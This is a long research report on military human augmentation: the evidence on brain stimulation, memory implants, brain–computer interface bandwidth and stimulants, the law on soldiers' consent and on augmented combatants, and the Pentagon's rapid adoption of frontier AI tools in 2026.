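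In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) explains why practical skills may be especially hard to speed up. Stimulation may help the brain change, but a skill such as cycling also depends on the learner's muscles, balance and senses. The learner has to make errors, feel them and correct them. Even a perfect copy of one pianist's brain activity would not fit another pianist's hands. On this view, stimulation could shorten a marksmanship course but not replace the practice.

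### Memory implants

The gains from memory implants are larger, but they were measured in people with epilepsy. *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Hampson et al., 2018) reports that short-term memory improved by 37 per cent during the task, and retention over a longer delay by 35 per cent. The researchers recorded how neurons in the hippocampus, a region essential for memory, fired when a patient successfully remembered an image. They then used a mathematical model of that pattern to stimulate the same region while the patient studied new images.

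In *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory* (2018), Ezzyat and colleagues trained software to recognise when a patient's brain was in a poor state for storing a word, and stimulated the side of the temporal lobe only at those moments. In 25 patients, recall improved by about 15 per cent.

Both the place and the timing of stimulation seem to matter. In 2016, Jacobs and colleagues stimulated the hippocampus and a neighbouring region in 49 patients without adjusting it to the state of the brain, and memory got worse. Results since 2018 have also been mixed. Roeder and colleagues (2024) tried to strengthen memory for particular kinds of image in 14 epilepsy patients. Stimulation noticeably changed performance in only about a fifth of cases, and some of those changes were for the worse.

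Epilepsy often damages memory, so these patients may have had more room to improve than a healthy soldier would. The tests lasted minutes or hours and used pictures or lists of words, and nobody has shown that an implant helps a healthy person remember a briefing.

### How fast is a brain–computer interface?

Information theory provides a common unit, the bit, for comparing an interface with a keyboard or speech. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Choosing one of 1,024 equally likely options takes ten bits, because ten such questions are enough to identify it.

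*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates how much information an expert typist transmits. At 120 words a minute and five characters a word, the typist produces ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist transmits about 10 bits per second. How hard the typist strikes each key does not count, because it doesn't change the text.

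Estimates for speech vary more. Zheng and Meister get 13 bits per second from a narrator who reads 160 words a minute. Coupé and colleagues (2019) put speech at about 39 bits per second across 17 languages. The gap comes largely from how each estimate handles prediction, since a word carries less information when a listener can predict more of it. Coupé and colleagues predicted each syllable only from the one before it, while Zheng and Meister's figure of one bit per character assumes a reader who uses much more of the preceding text.

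Implants have approached the lower end of this range. Zheng and Meister cite a device from 2021 that decoded a paralysed man's attempts at handwriting at 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second. A speech implant from 2023 reached 62 words a minute, or 5.2 bits per second, but that figure overstates its performance because the device got about one word in four wrong with a large vocabulary. Card and colleagues (2024) achieved about 97 per cent accuracy with another patient, but at about 32 words a minute.

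Non-invasive devices, which need no surgery, are much slower. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports 0.32 to 0.47 bits per second for one commercial device, compared with 4.8 to 6.4 for a mouse on the same tasks. Better non-invasive devices may exist.

Suppose an officer has to send a 60-word order, which contains about 300 bits.

| Method | Bits per second | Time to send the order |
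|---|---|---|
| Speech at a narrator's pace | 13 | 23 seconds |
| Expert typing | 10 | 30 seconds |
| Mouse | 4.8–6.4 | 47–63 seconds |
| Speech implant, 2023 | 5.2 | 58 seconds |
| Handwriting implant, 2021 | 1.5 | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| Brainfingers | 0.32–0.47 | 11–16 minutes |

The comparison is rough because the mouse and Brainfingers figures measure pointing at targets, and it assumes that the officer could turn pointing into text without losing any information. Still, a healthy officer would communicate faster with a radio than with any brain–computer interface in the table. For a patient who can't speak or move, even the slowest implant could be a great improvement.

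Matt Angle writes in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that implants inside the cortex now allow communication at about average typing and texting speeds. His company, Paradromics, makes implants, so he has a commercial interest in that claim. Even if he is right, average typing is much slower than the 120 words a minute in the example.

### Would a faster link help people keep up with machines?

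Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink, has said that people need a high-bandwidth link to AI because "we have a bandwidth problem" and fingers are too slow. Militaries have a similar hope that a better interface would let an operator keep pace with a swarm of drones. Zheng and Meister think this hope rests on an illusion. They predict that Musk could just use a telephone, because his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second no matter how many electrodes he had.

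They argue that the limit lies in thought itself, not in the fingers. They drew on almost a century of existing studies and did not run new experiments. In one of their examples, blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory, so the looking and the moving can be timed separately. A cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. A record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second, and took a similar time to make the moves. If the hands were the bottleneck, the moves should have taken much longer than the looking.

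Memory contests give similar numbers. A champion who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes took in about 5 bits per second, and one who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18. The senses collect around a billion bits per second, about 100 million times as much as a person acts on. Zheng and Meister say nobody can fully explain this gap, but they suspect it is related to how people think about one thing at a time, as even chess grandmasters do when they consider possible moves.

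If human thought is limited to 10 bits per second, a faster link between brain and machine would reduce the delay between a decision and its effect, but people would not decide any faster. At that rate, a person processes half a bit in the 50 milliseconds that DARPA allowed its brain-reading headset, which is less than a single yes-or-no choice requires.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, told The New York Times (2024) that the figure leaves out the unconscious signals the nervous system uses to control the body, and that including them would give a far higher rate. Angle makes a similar point, calculating that it takes about 465 bits per second to describe the position of just 14 groups of joints ten times a second, with ten possible positions each. The omission matters more to someone who wants to control a robotic body as naturally as their own than to a commander, whose problem is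 choosing what to do.

Angle also argues that slow decisions still require detailed recordings, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a number plate. This is a good reason to doubt that a cheap headband will do, but it does not change the limit on how fast people decide. His other main point is that people value rich experience and want to control their own movements, and would not accept a spoken description in place of sight. This is a strong argument for medical implants, but it gives militaries little reason to use them.

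The rate also varies more between tasks than the headline number suggests. Zheng and Meister's table lists reading at 28 to 45 bits per second and object recognition at 30 to 50. But even at 50 bits per second, people would be far slower than computers. When AI systems play the strategy game StarCraft against humans, the organisers have to slow them down to a human rate of action to make the contest fair.

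Jiang takes a position between the two sides. Existing measurements all come from people using their natural bodies, so they leave open whether the brain forms plans faster than the body can carry them out. Better interfaces can still improve performance by correcting errors, predicting what the user wants and shortening the path from intention to action. But a sensitive device also picks up words the user only considered and movements the user prepared and then cancelled. Someone has to confirm which of these the user meant, which takes time. Skipping that step would be dangerous when the operator controls armed drones.

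Jiang's account of skilled movement suggests a more promising use of a low-bandwidth link. Someone turning a Rubik's cube decides only which face to turn, and practised reflexes move the fingers. Similarly, an operator could use a few bits to choose a drone swarm's goal, and software could work out each drone's path. But the gain in speed would come mostly from the drones' autonomy, and the operator could give the same order by voice. A BCI would help mainly when the operator's hands and voice were busy, or when he had to stay silent. The bandwidth argument also does not apply to devices that only monitor the brain for fatigue, since the wearer does not need to communicate anything.

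### From the laboratory to the field

Danger changes how people perform, which makes laboratory results hard to apply to combat. One of the five experiments in Caldwell's analysis took place in a real helicopter, where the drug's effect was smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Caldwell attributes this to the serious consequences of a mistake in the air, which keep even a tired pilot on placebo more alert. In *Evaluating Performance Effects of a Medication (Dexedrine)*, Caldwell, Roberts and Jones compared ten pilots in a simulator with ten in an aircraft and found clear effects in both for only half the manoeuvres. They put more weight on weather, turbulence and radio traffic, which make flying errors harder to measure.

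If danger keeps pilots awake, stimulants will help them less in combat than in a simulator. If turbulence merely obscures the measurements, stimulants have their full benefit in flight, but researchers can't detect it. Both explanations may be true, and researchers can't separate them by comparing two groups of ten pilots.

Realistic tests have their own problems. Ojanen describes a virtual-reality test of close-quarters fighting in which Dutch special forces did better than their support units, as one would expect. But the test did not detect any effect of sleep deprivation, so it would not show whether a drug or device reverses that effect.

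Scores on simple laboratory tests have some connection with performance on military tasks. In a study of 356 US soldiers that Ojanen also covers, those with better sustained attention and working memory were more accurate in augmented-reality drills, including decisions about whether to shoot. This finding helps with selecting soldiers, but it does not prove that raising a soldier's attention score with a drug would make him shoot more accurately, because people with good attention may differ from others in many ways. In another study, of 387 soldiers, even a broad set of tests did not predict individual performance well.

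Real operations can also last much longer than the trials. The US Army field manual that Caldwell quotes warned soldiers to expect three to five days without regular sleep, and possibly without any, but his pooled results stop at about 40 hours. He recommends stimulants only as a temporary measure when nothing else is feasible. He notes that cockpit naps also work, although regulations or mission demands often prevent them.

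## Can soldiers refuse augmentation, and how does the law treat those who accept?

A soldier's power to refuse augmentation depends largely on whether it is still experimental. US law generally requires consent for research and for drugs that regulators have not approved for the intended use. Once a drug is approved for that use, commanders can usually make it compulsory. France's defence ethics committee also treats consent as the default but lets commanders override it. Most lawyers writing on the subject treat soldiers who accept augmentation as people and combatants, however closely a device ties them to a weapon. It is less clear how someone with an active implant can surrender, or who is to blame when software influences a decision to fire.

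### Why consent is harder in uniform

Consent normally means that a person understands the risks and can say no without penalty. Soldiers' superiors can order them into danger, write their assessments and influence their next postings, so even a genuine request may feel like an order. The Pentagon's research rules forbid superiors to influence a subordinate's decision about joining a study and bar them from recruitment sessions. But these rules apply only to research, so they cover the trainee air traffic controllers in the Air Force's nerve-stimulation trial but would not cover a squadron given the same device as ordinary equipment.

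Comrades also put pressure on soldiers to accept augmentation, which the French Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Augmented Soldier* (2020) calls "implicit coercion". Augmented soldiers may see the others in their unit as a hindrance or even a danger, and the others may then feel they have to catch up. The committee recommends that soldiers with the same qualifications and mission should generally receive the same augmentation, unless they are medically unfit for it. That would avoid splitting the unit but make a soldier who refused stand out more.

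A soldier who refuses can also lose the job he wants. In 2002 the US Air Force's consent form for dextroamphetamine stated that taking the drug was voluntary, but that commanders could declare pilots unfit for a mission if they declined it when they seemed to need it. The rule had a safety purpose, since an exhausted pilot endangers other people, but it also gave pilots who wanted to fly a strong reason to sign.

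Secrecy can make informed consent impossible. James Stanley, a US Army sergeant, volunteered in 1958 for what he thought was a test of protective clothing, but the Army secretly gave him LSD. He found out in 1975, when the Army asked him to take part in a follow-up study. Even without deception, the rules of a classified programme may stop a soldier from consulting an outside doctor or reading the results of earlier trials.

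### Does enlistment already settle the matter?

Some argue that soldiers accepted far greater risks when they enlisted. A commander may order a platoon to attack a machine gun, so it seems odd that he may not order it to take a much less dangerous tablet that might keep its members alive. Soldiers also depend on one another to stay awake. French law supports part of this argument, since the defence code requires a spirit of sacrifice that may extend to death and lets the state restrict soldiers' rights.

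*Enhanced Warfighters* (Lin, Mehlman and Abney, 2013) compares three models from bioethics. Consent is central to the research and medical models, while the public-health model allows some compulsion for the good of the group, as with vaccination. None of them fits military augmentation well, because a healthy soldier is not a patient, the aim may not be to gain knowledge, and the group that benefits is an armed force. The paper proposes a hybrid framework whose tests include a legitimate military purpose, necessity, and benefits that outweigh the risks.

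The main reply to the enlistment argument is that recruits accept the dangers of fighting and training for a limited time. They do not agree to let their own side deliberately change their bodies or minds in ways that outlast their service. They also could not have weighed the risks of a procedure invented after they enlisted. Changes to the mind raise a further problem, because a device that alters a soldier's motivation may also alter his willingness to have it switched off.

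But permanence alone cannot be the test, because armed forces have long made vaccines compulsory, and a vaccine makes a lasting change to the immune system. A better test is whether an intervention has well-studied risks, protects the soldier's own health and leaves his judgement unaffected, as an established vaccine does. The enlistment argument is therefore fairly convincing for a tested malaria drug but weak for a brain implant. The French committee rejects that argument completely for any augmentation with unstudied side effects. It considers an appeal to the "ultimate sacrifice" inadmissible even in the most extreme situations.

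### What US law requires

Section 980 of title 10 of the US Code bars the Pentagon from funding research on a human subject without informed consent in advance. The Secretary of Defense may waive this for a specific project to develop a medical product that the armed forces need, but only if the research may directly benefit the subject. That leaves little room to force healthy soldiers into an experiment. However, the section applies only to research, a limit that became important in the Gulf War.

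In December 1990, at the Pentagon's request, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued a rule that let the military give troops unapproved drugs without their consent when obtaining it was not feasible. The agency granted waivers for a botulism vaccine and for pyridostigmine bromide, a tablet meant to protect against the nerve agent soman. About 250,000 American troops took the tablets. A soldier sued, and in *Doe v. Sullivan* (1991) a federal appeals court upheld the rule. Section 980 did not help him because the military was using the drugs to protect troops, not conducting a study. Soldiers therefore had less protection when the military used an unproven drug on a large scale than they would have in a small, careful trial.

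Scientists still disagree about whether the tablets caused lasting harm. In 2008 a federal advisory committee concluded that they were one cause of Gulf War illness, a chronic condition that includes pain, fatigue and memory problems. Reviews by the Institute of Medicine found the evidence insufficient. The question is harder to settle because the military kept poor records of who took the tablets and how many they took.

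Congress responded with section 1107, which it passed in 1997 and tightened a year later. The military must now tell troops when a drug is investigational or unapproved for its intended use, why they are receiving it, and what side effects it may have. Only the President can waive the requirement for their consent, and only for a particular military operation, after determining in writing that obtaining consent is not in the interests of national security.

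The Pentagon began compulsory anthrax vaccination in 1998 and punished or discharged some of those who refused. Six anonymous plaintiffs challenged the programme under this law in *Doe v. Rumsfeld*. They argued that the vaccine, licensed since 1970, was not approved for inhaled anthrax, the form that a weapon would most likely cause. In December 2003 Judge Emmet Sullivan agreed and halted compulsory vaccination. He wrote that without consent or a presidential waiver, the government could not make troops "serve as guinea pigs for experimental drugs".

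Eight days later the FDA declared the vaccine effective against inhaled anthrax, and Sullivan soon lifted most of his order. In October 2004 he halted the programme again because the agency had not properly sought public comment. The FDA repeated the process and reached the same conclusion in December 2005. In October 2006 the Pentagon announced that it would resume compulsory vaccination for troops at higher risk. Because the plaintiffs had won on the vaccine's regulatory status without establishing a general right to refuse, soldiers' right to refuse it changed with that status.

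The Pentagon made Covid-19 vaccination compulsory in August 2021, a day after the FDA first gave a Covid vaccine full approval, and later discharged more than 8,000 people who refused. Congress forced it to drop the requirement at the end of 2022, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered the military to offer reinstatement to those it had discharged.

For now, the link between approval and compulsion gives soldiers some protection against cognitive enhancers. The FDA normally approves drugs to treat medical conditions, and it has not approved dextroamphetamine or modafinil to keep healthy people awake on operations. Section 1107 therefore applies when the military uses either drug for this purpose. But it covers only drugs, and Congress does not appear to have passed an equivalent for medical devices. If the military issued sentries a nerve stimulator approved for headaches to keep them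 alert, they would have a weaker basis for refusing it than for refusing a tablet.

### Stimulants and the Tarnak Farm bombing

In April 2002 Major Harry Schmidt, an American F-16 pilot, bombed Canadian soldiers training at Tarnak Farm, near Kandahar in Afghanistan, killing four and wounding eight. Schmidt had mistaken their live firing for an attack, and he declared that he was acting in self-defence, although controllers had told him to hold fire. The Air Force charged him and his flight leader, Major William Umbach, with involuntary manslaughter, aggravated assault and dereliction of duty.

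Both men had taken dextroamphetamine. At a hearing in January 2003, their lawyers argued that the Air Force had effectively pressured them to take the drug and that it might have impaired their judgement. They pointed to the consent form. The Air Force replied that its pilots used the drug voluntarily and had a long record of using it safely.

The case never reached a court-martial, so no court decided whether the drug had contributed. The Air Force dropped the manslaughter and assault charges in 2003. It reprimanded Umbach and allowed him to retire. In 2004 a general found Schmidt guilty of dereliction of duty in a disciplinary hearing, reprimanded him and fined him about $5,700.

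The drug trials cannot settle the question either. They mostly measured how accurately tired pilots flew, so they provide little evidence about whether a pilot who believes he is under fire would wait for permission to attack. Without the drug, fatigue might also have impaired Schmidt's judgement. But the case does show that an armed force takes a legal risk when it issues a drug that affects the mind, because the user can argue that the force shares the blame if something goes wrong.

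### What the French committee permits and forbids

The French defence ministry asked for the opinion in January 2020 and published it that December. The committee considered only what might be possible within about ten years. It defined augmentation more narrowly than the British and German planners did, covering only methods that cross "the body barrier". This includes vaccines, slow-release caffeine tablets and brain implants, but not exoskeletons that need no surgery.

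Within these limits, the committee is fairly permissive. It wants research to be very open so that France does not fall behind, and it sees no conflict between augmentation and military values such as courage, as long as its use is regulated and proportionate. It says commanders should compare each augmentation with simpler alternatives, such as night-vision binoculars instead of eye surgery, and should not normally use augmentation to justify less rest or longer duty.

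Soldiers must normally consent to augmentation, but commanders may override this requirement after weighing the risks, the expected benefit and the situation. The committee cites compulsory vaccination and malaria treatment as precedents. Drugs that alter alertness still require each soldier's consent. In 2011, 37 per cent of the French air force pilots in the Libyan operation Harmattan did not take slow-release caffeine, despite flying at night. The committee concludes that forces can operate without compelling anyone to take it. Even when commanders override consent, they must tell soldiers the risks, keep a record and monitor their health afterwards.

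The committee also set limits that commanders may not cross, even with a soldier's consent. It rules out:

- any augmentation that would reduce a soldier's control over the use of force, make him less humane or violate human dignity
- cognitive augmentation that would affect his free will in deciding to fire
- augmentation that could lead him to breach military discipline
- eugenic or genetic modification
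- anything that would jeopardise his place in society or his return to civilian life
- any augmentation whose effects nobody has first researched

In *Yes to Iron Man, No to Spiderman!*, Bourgois (2021) considers that the opinion put France at the forefront. His title echoes a remark by Florence Parly, then the defence minister, who accepted Iron Man's armour but rejected Spider-Man's genetic mutation. However, the opinion is only advice, and some of its limits are vague. Commanders have always tried to make soldiers less afraid, and the committee does not specify how much a drug may reduce fear before it threatens soldiers' humanity. Ruling out implants in principle is also easier when there is little pressure to use them. According to the committee's list, the French armed forces had none of the implants it considered, including ones for controlling weapons or stimulating the brain.

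### Discharge, aftercare and neural data

The committee wants augmentations to be reversible where possible, but admits that nobody can guarantee this. It gives two fictional examples of soldiers who could not return to civilian life. One has a prosthetic arm that is also a weapon and cannot be removed. The other cannot bear to live without his augmentation. The committee suggests using the rest period after a mission to wean soldiers off an augmentation before they rejoin their families.

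Lubell and Al-Khateeb (2022) point out in *Cyborg Soldiers* that even a removable neural interface may leave lasting changes in the brain. Removing an implant requires another operation, which a veteran may reasonably refuse, but keeping it may mean years of repairs and software updates. Around 2020, the American company Second Sight stopped supporting its retinal implants, leaving more than 350 civilian patients with obsolete electronics in their eyes. A military implant may also contain classified technology that the armed force wants back.

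American veterans can receive care and compensation for a disability linked to their service, but they usually have to show the link. That is difficult if the programme was secret or kept poor records. Congress eased this burden for Gulf War veterans in 1994 by allowing compensation for undiagnosed illnesses. Veterans can rarely sue the government. In 1987 the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that James Stanley could not sue over the LSD the Army had secretly given him, because courts generally do not hear claims for injuries that arise from military service. Since 2019 Congress has allowed administrative claims for malpractice in military hospitals, but these would not cover every harm from a device used on operations.

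Neural data raises a similar problem, because a headset's recordings can remain after a soldier stops using it. No federal statute clearly gives American soldiers ownership of their brain data. Health-privacy rules let military doctors give commanders the information needed to judge whether a soldier is fit for duty. Colorado and California passed laws protecting neural data in 2024, but these govern how businesses handle consumers' data. A recording made to detect fatigue might later reveal a neurological illness or influence a promotion.

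Some scientists told Sternstein that AI's ability to monitor a soldier's mental state, visual experience or inner speech may improve faster than the means of protecting that data. The risk is smaller for the Air Force's headphones and helmets, because scalp signals are too blurred to reveal someone's thoughts in detail. But better software may reveal more from old recordings, so consent to today's analysis may not cover what a later system can find.

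### Is an augmented soldier a person or a weapon?

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, distinguishes between people and weapons. *Merging man and machine* (Koecke, 2025) compares an implant to a gun fused to a soldier's hand. The soldier is still a person, and only the gun is a weapon, because he decides how to use it. Lin and colleagues suggested avoiding the need for this distinction by treating all soldiers as weapons, augmented or not. Koecke reports that critics replied that this would degrade people to instruments.

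Koecke nevertheless argues that a soldier who controls a weapon through an implant becomes part of a weapon system. An enemy can use a captured rifle, but a machine gun linked to one person's brain will not fire without that person. She concludes that the soldier is both a combatant and a "means of warfare", a legal term that covers weapons and the equipment used to attack with them. Federmann Cyber Security Center's *No More Humans?* discusses the similar view that implanted electrodes make the soldier part of the system because the two are hard to separate. The article objects that the technology is too varied to divide simply into implants and external sensors.

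The French committee instead describes a brain implant that controls an armed drone as a "method" of warfare. The term has little effect on the state's duty to check that the system is lawful, because the treaty requirement to review new weapons covers both means and methods. It also gives enemies no new right to attack the soldier in battle, since they may already target combatants. The danger would come if the law stopped treating the soldier as a person, because enemies must protect a wounded soldier but may destroy an abandoned weapon.

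An augmented soldier also has the same protection from cruel weapons as anyone else. The legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky expects armed forces to argue otherwise. He compares this with the 1899 debate over banning expanding bullets, when the British delegate John Ardagh claimed that "savages" did not deserve the same treatment as civilised enemies. Another delegate immediately condemned the claim. Armed forces might now say that soldiers who feel no pain can only be stopped by something worse than an ordinary bullet.

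Lubell and Al-Khateeb consider an attack on soldiers' implants. An electromagnetic pulse or malicious code might disable hundreds of brain–computer interfaces at once, but it might also damage the users' brains. The law prohibits superfluous injury and unnecessary suffering, so the attacker would have to consider that harm even though the users were lawful targets. The pulse might also injure medics or wounded soldiers with implants, whom the law protects from attack.

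### How does someone with an implant surrender?

A soldier who surrenders normally puts down his weapon and raises his hands. Lubell and Al-Khateeb point out that a soldier cannot put down an implant, and so might never be able to show that he is no longer a threat. They suggest that soldiers should be able to switch such devices off themselves.

An unconscious soldier cannot switch off an implant that is sending his location, and perhaps what he sees and hears, to headquarters. International law protects people who are wounded or have surrendered, provided they abstain from hostile acts. Abstaining implies a choice, so it would be unfair to treat an automatic transmission as the wounded man's own act. But the transmission would still be a security problem for his captors. Lubell and Al-Khateeb propose that the two sides agree on a way to confirm that a device is inactive, though they admit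 this would be difficult without compromising security.

Captors may take a prisoner's weapons and military equipment, but the Third Geneva Convention forbids physical mutilation, and the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids medical procedures that his health does not call for. Cutting out an implant for security reasons would therefore be very hard to defend. Blocking its signal or holding him in a shielded room would be much easier to justify, as long as neither injured him. Captors must also provide medical care, which may be impossible if they don't understand the device. Lubell and Al-Khateeb ask whether the captors would then have to request instructions from the enemy, perhaps through the Red Cross. They recommend designing implants so that doctors can treat the user without knowing how the device works.

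A soldier might also exploit the uncertainty by pretending to surrender and then using his implant to launch a strike that kills his captors. This would be perfidy, the crime of inviting an enemy's trust in legal protection in order to betray it. Perfidy requires intent, so a soldier whose implant merely kept transmitting would not be guilty of it. But fear of such an attack could make troops less willing to accept surrender from an enemy known to use implants.

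*Soldier 2.0* (Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner, 2016) considers augmented soldiers in detention both as guards and as prisoners. A captor with a two-way interface might try to extract information from a prisoner's brain. Lubell and Al-Khateeb warn that using memory technology on captives in this way could violate the bans on torture, ill-treatment and experiments on detainees.

### Who is responsible when a machine influences a thought?

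Lubell and Al-Khateeb imagine an AI system that analyses what a soldier sees and sends a warning directly to his brain, much as a comrade might shout "enemy to your left". The soldier knows that a shout comes from someone else, and may ignore a comrade who often panics, but he might find it hard to distinguish a signal inside his head from his own perception. They also consider it unrealistic to expect him to question the system, since it exists to make him react faster. Existing interfaces can produce simple sensations such as touch, but they are far from being able to send warnings that feel like thoughts.

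Under the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, a conviction normally requires intent and knowledge. A soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian for a fighter because of a false alert from an implant may lack the necessary intent, just as he might after a false radio report. But implants create a new problem of evidence. A court can ask who sent a radio report and what it said, but for an implant it might need a timed log of everything the software sent, and even that would not show how the soldier experienced it.

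The international lawyer Gregor Noll argues that the law assumes one human being does the thinking and can put it into language, whereas neuroweapons spread thinking across people and machines and largely remove the role of language. In his view, this also blurs the line between superior and subordinate, on which responsibility depends. He concludes that nobody can assess whether future uses would be lawful. Koecke objects that soldiers in the heat of combat do not reason through the law in words either. Her objection weakens Noll's broadest claim, but it does not resolve how a court should divide responsibility between a soldier and his software.

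Koecke's examples show how much the lawfulness of a brain-computer interface depends on its design. In the first, a soldier controls a machine gun on a remote vehicle by imagining that he is pressing a button. She considers this lawful because he chooses when to fire. In the second, he sees rapid images of the vehicle's surroundings, and the interface fires when his brain recognises a target. This happens 250 to 500 milliseconds after he sees the target, before he is aware of recognising it. He can shut the system down, but he cannot veto an individual shot. A man firing a rifle near the troops might be a fighter, or a herder shooting a wolf. Koecke concludes that the second design is unlawful because the same soldier could make the decision consciously. It would also breach the French committee's rule on free will.

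She rejects the argument that soldiers must fire subconsciously to be fast enough. If the law forbade it, she says, neither side would gain an advantage, but that assumes the enemy would obey, which many defence planners doubt. A stronger objection to the argument is that image-recognition software can already classify a picture faster than a human brain can, so an armed force that cared only about speed would not need the soldier. If it wanted his judgement, it would have to give him time to use it.

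Drugs and brain stimulation raise a separate question about the soldier's state of mind. The Rome Statute excuses someone whose intoxication destroyed his ability to understand or control his conduct, but not if he became intoxicated voluntarily and knew or ignored the risk that he would commit a crime. It is unclear whether a pilot who takes a drug to avoid being grounded does so voluntarily. Brain stimulation may not count as intoxication, so a court would have to reason by analogy. Lloyd and Lambert (2026), in *Neurotechnology & the law*, also connect memory modulation with accountability for war crimes. A treatment that weakened a soldier's traumatic memories might relieve his suffering but also destroy his value as a witness.

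*The Law on Brain Technologies in Warfare* (2026), by William Boothby, a retired RAF air commodore, examines how existing law applies to thought-controlled weapons, devices that monitor or influence the brain, and artificial brains. *Emerging Technologies*, a collection from the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point, includes a series of posts on the book. They cover liability for thought-controlled weapons, the hacking of brain–computer interfaces, human rights, and "brain fingerprinting", which uses brain responses to test whether a detainee recognises something. Nearly all of this debate is still hypothetical, and no court has tried a soldier for something he did through a brain–computer interface.

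Even if no individual is guilty, the state is still responsible. Under the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation for violations. This includes acts that result from decisions that began in software the government connected to a soldier's brain.

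## How far have armed forces adopted frontier AI?

Frontier AI has spread through the US armed forces much faster than any device that connects to the brain. By September 2026, more than 2 million people had used the Pentagon's chatbot platform in a single week, and over 100,000 were using Maven, a system that helps commanders find and strike targets. Most documented use of frontier models is office work. Officials credit Maven with speeding up the war with Iran, but have not published figures that would let outsiders judge how much the AI contributed. Other countries disclose less about their military use of frontier AI.

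### The January 2026 strategy

Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, set out current policy in a memorandum dated 9 January (Department of War, 2026). He ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) notes that the Biden administration's 2023 strategy also sought rapid adoption of commercial models, but gave far less detail about how to achieve it. Hegseth named seven projects to lead this effort, two of which involve AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

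| Project | Area | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Elite units and technology companies test new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | AI agents support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" |
| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Better simulations, with faster feedback between simulation and operations |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Technical intelligence leads to new weapons "in hours not years" |
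| Project Grant | Intelligence | Deterrence becomes more dynamic and its results easier to interpret |
| GenAI.mil | Administration | Three million personnel get access to leading commercial models |
| Enterprise Agents | Administration | Offices learn to build and deploy agents for routine work |

Each project has a single leader, who reports monthly and had six months to give future users a first demonstration. Agent Network comes closest to decisions about killing because it involves the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. The Pentagon's AI office, then called the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), started this project with the command responsible for the Indo-Pacific and planned to deploy the first targeting agents within a year.

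Hegseth also wants the latest models on military networks within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. Companies replace their best models every few months, so slow approval would leave troops with outdated ones. But 30 days is a short time to find out how a new model fails at military tasks.

New suppliers have taken much longer than 30 days to get their models to users. The Department of War announced a partnership with OpenAI about two months after GenAI.mil opened (*GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*). ChatGPT reached users only on 31 August, after months of security testing (Tucker 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Updates from an existing supplier should be quicker, so this delay does not show that the 30-day rule is unworkable.

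To speed up approvals, Hegseth created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive "non-statutory" requirements, meaning rules set by the Pentagon rather than by Congress in law. His list of barriers includes testing, certification and the security approval that software needs before it can run on a military network. The board could therefore drop a safety test unless a statute requires it. Hegseth did not ask the board to publish its waivers, so outsiders may never learn which tests it has dropped. The Navy is moving in the same direction with a July strategy that would "push risk determinations to the lowest level", according to the U.S. Navy's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Signs Strategy to Weaponize Data* (2026). This could leave those decisions to junior commanders who know their missions well but may know little about how a model behaves.

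Within 180 days, every Pentagon contract for AI services had to permit "any lawful use". AI companies normally attach usage policies to their models, and Hegseth wanted models whose policies do not restrict lawful military applications. Anthropic insisted on two such restrictions and lost its place in classified systems in the dispute that followed. Defense One notes that Hegseth left out the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI but did not explicitly withdraw the department's long-standing preference for human control over the use of force. Commanders could interpret that preference differently, or ignore it.

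Hegseth judged that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment. In an AI strategy the word most naturally has its technical sense, although officials also use it for agreement between offices. He offered no evidence for the comparison, and the balance of risks is unlikely to be the same for every use, so each system needs a separate judgement. A chatbot's mistake on a travel form might waste an hour. An agent that applies the wrong definition of a target could get civilians killed, but a force whose software is slower than the enemy's could also lose lives.

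The memorandum also gives managers a reason to raise AI usage whether or not a tool helps, which affects how much weight to give the Pentagon's usage figures. Hegseth ordered the CDAO to measure how much people use each AI system and how it affects missions, and said these measures should be the main basis for future funding. Exercises that don't use AI may have their budgets reviewed.

### What people do with GenAI.mil

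GenAI.mil is a website where soldiers, civilian employees and contractors can use commercial language models. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. At the end of August 2026 the Pentagon added versions of ChatGPT and of Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that all three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data. The Pentagon expects its version of ChatGPT to help with planning, policy, logistics and administration, including filling in travel forms.

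Some of the officials' counts of AI users conflict. In June, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that 1.5 million of the department's 3.5 million people were using AI every day, up from 80,000 users in December (DefenseScoop, 2026). That can hardly be right, because the CDAO (2026) reported that just over 1.6 million people had used GenAI.mil at all in its first six months, so nearly all of them would have had to use it daily. Fortune (2026) gave a total of 1.7 million users at the end of August. In September, shortly after ChatGPT and Grok arrived, Graham (2026) reported that GenAI.mil had more than 2 million users in one week. A weekly count is better evidence of regular use than a running total, though it still includes anyone who asked a single question.

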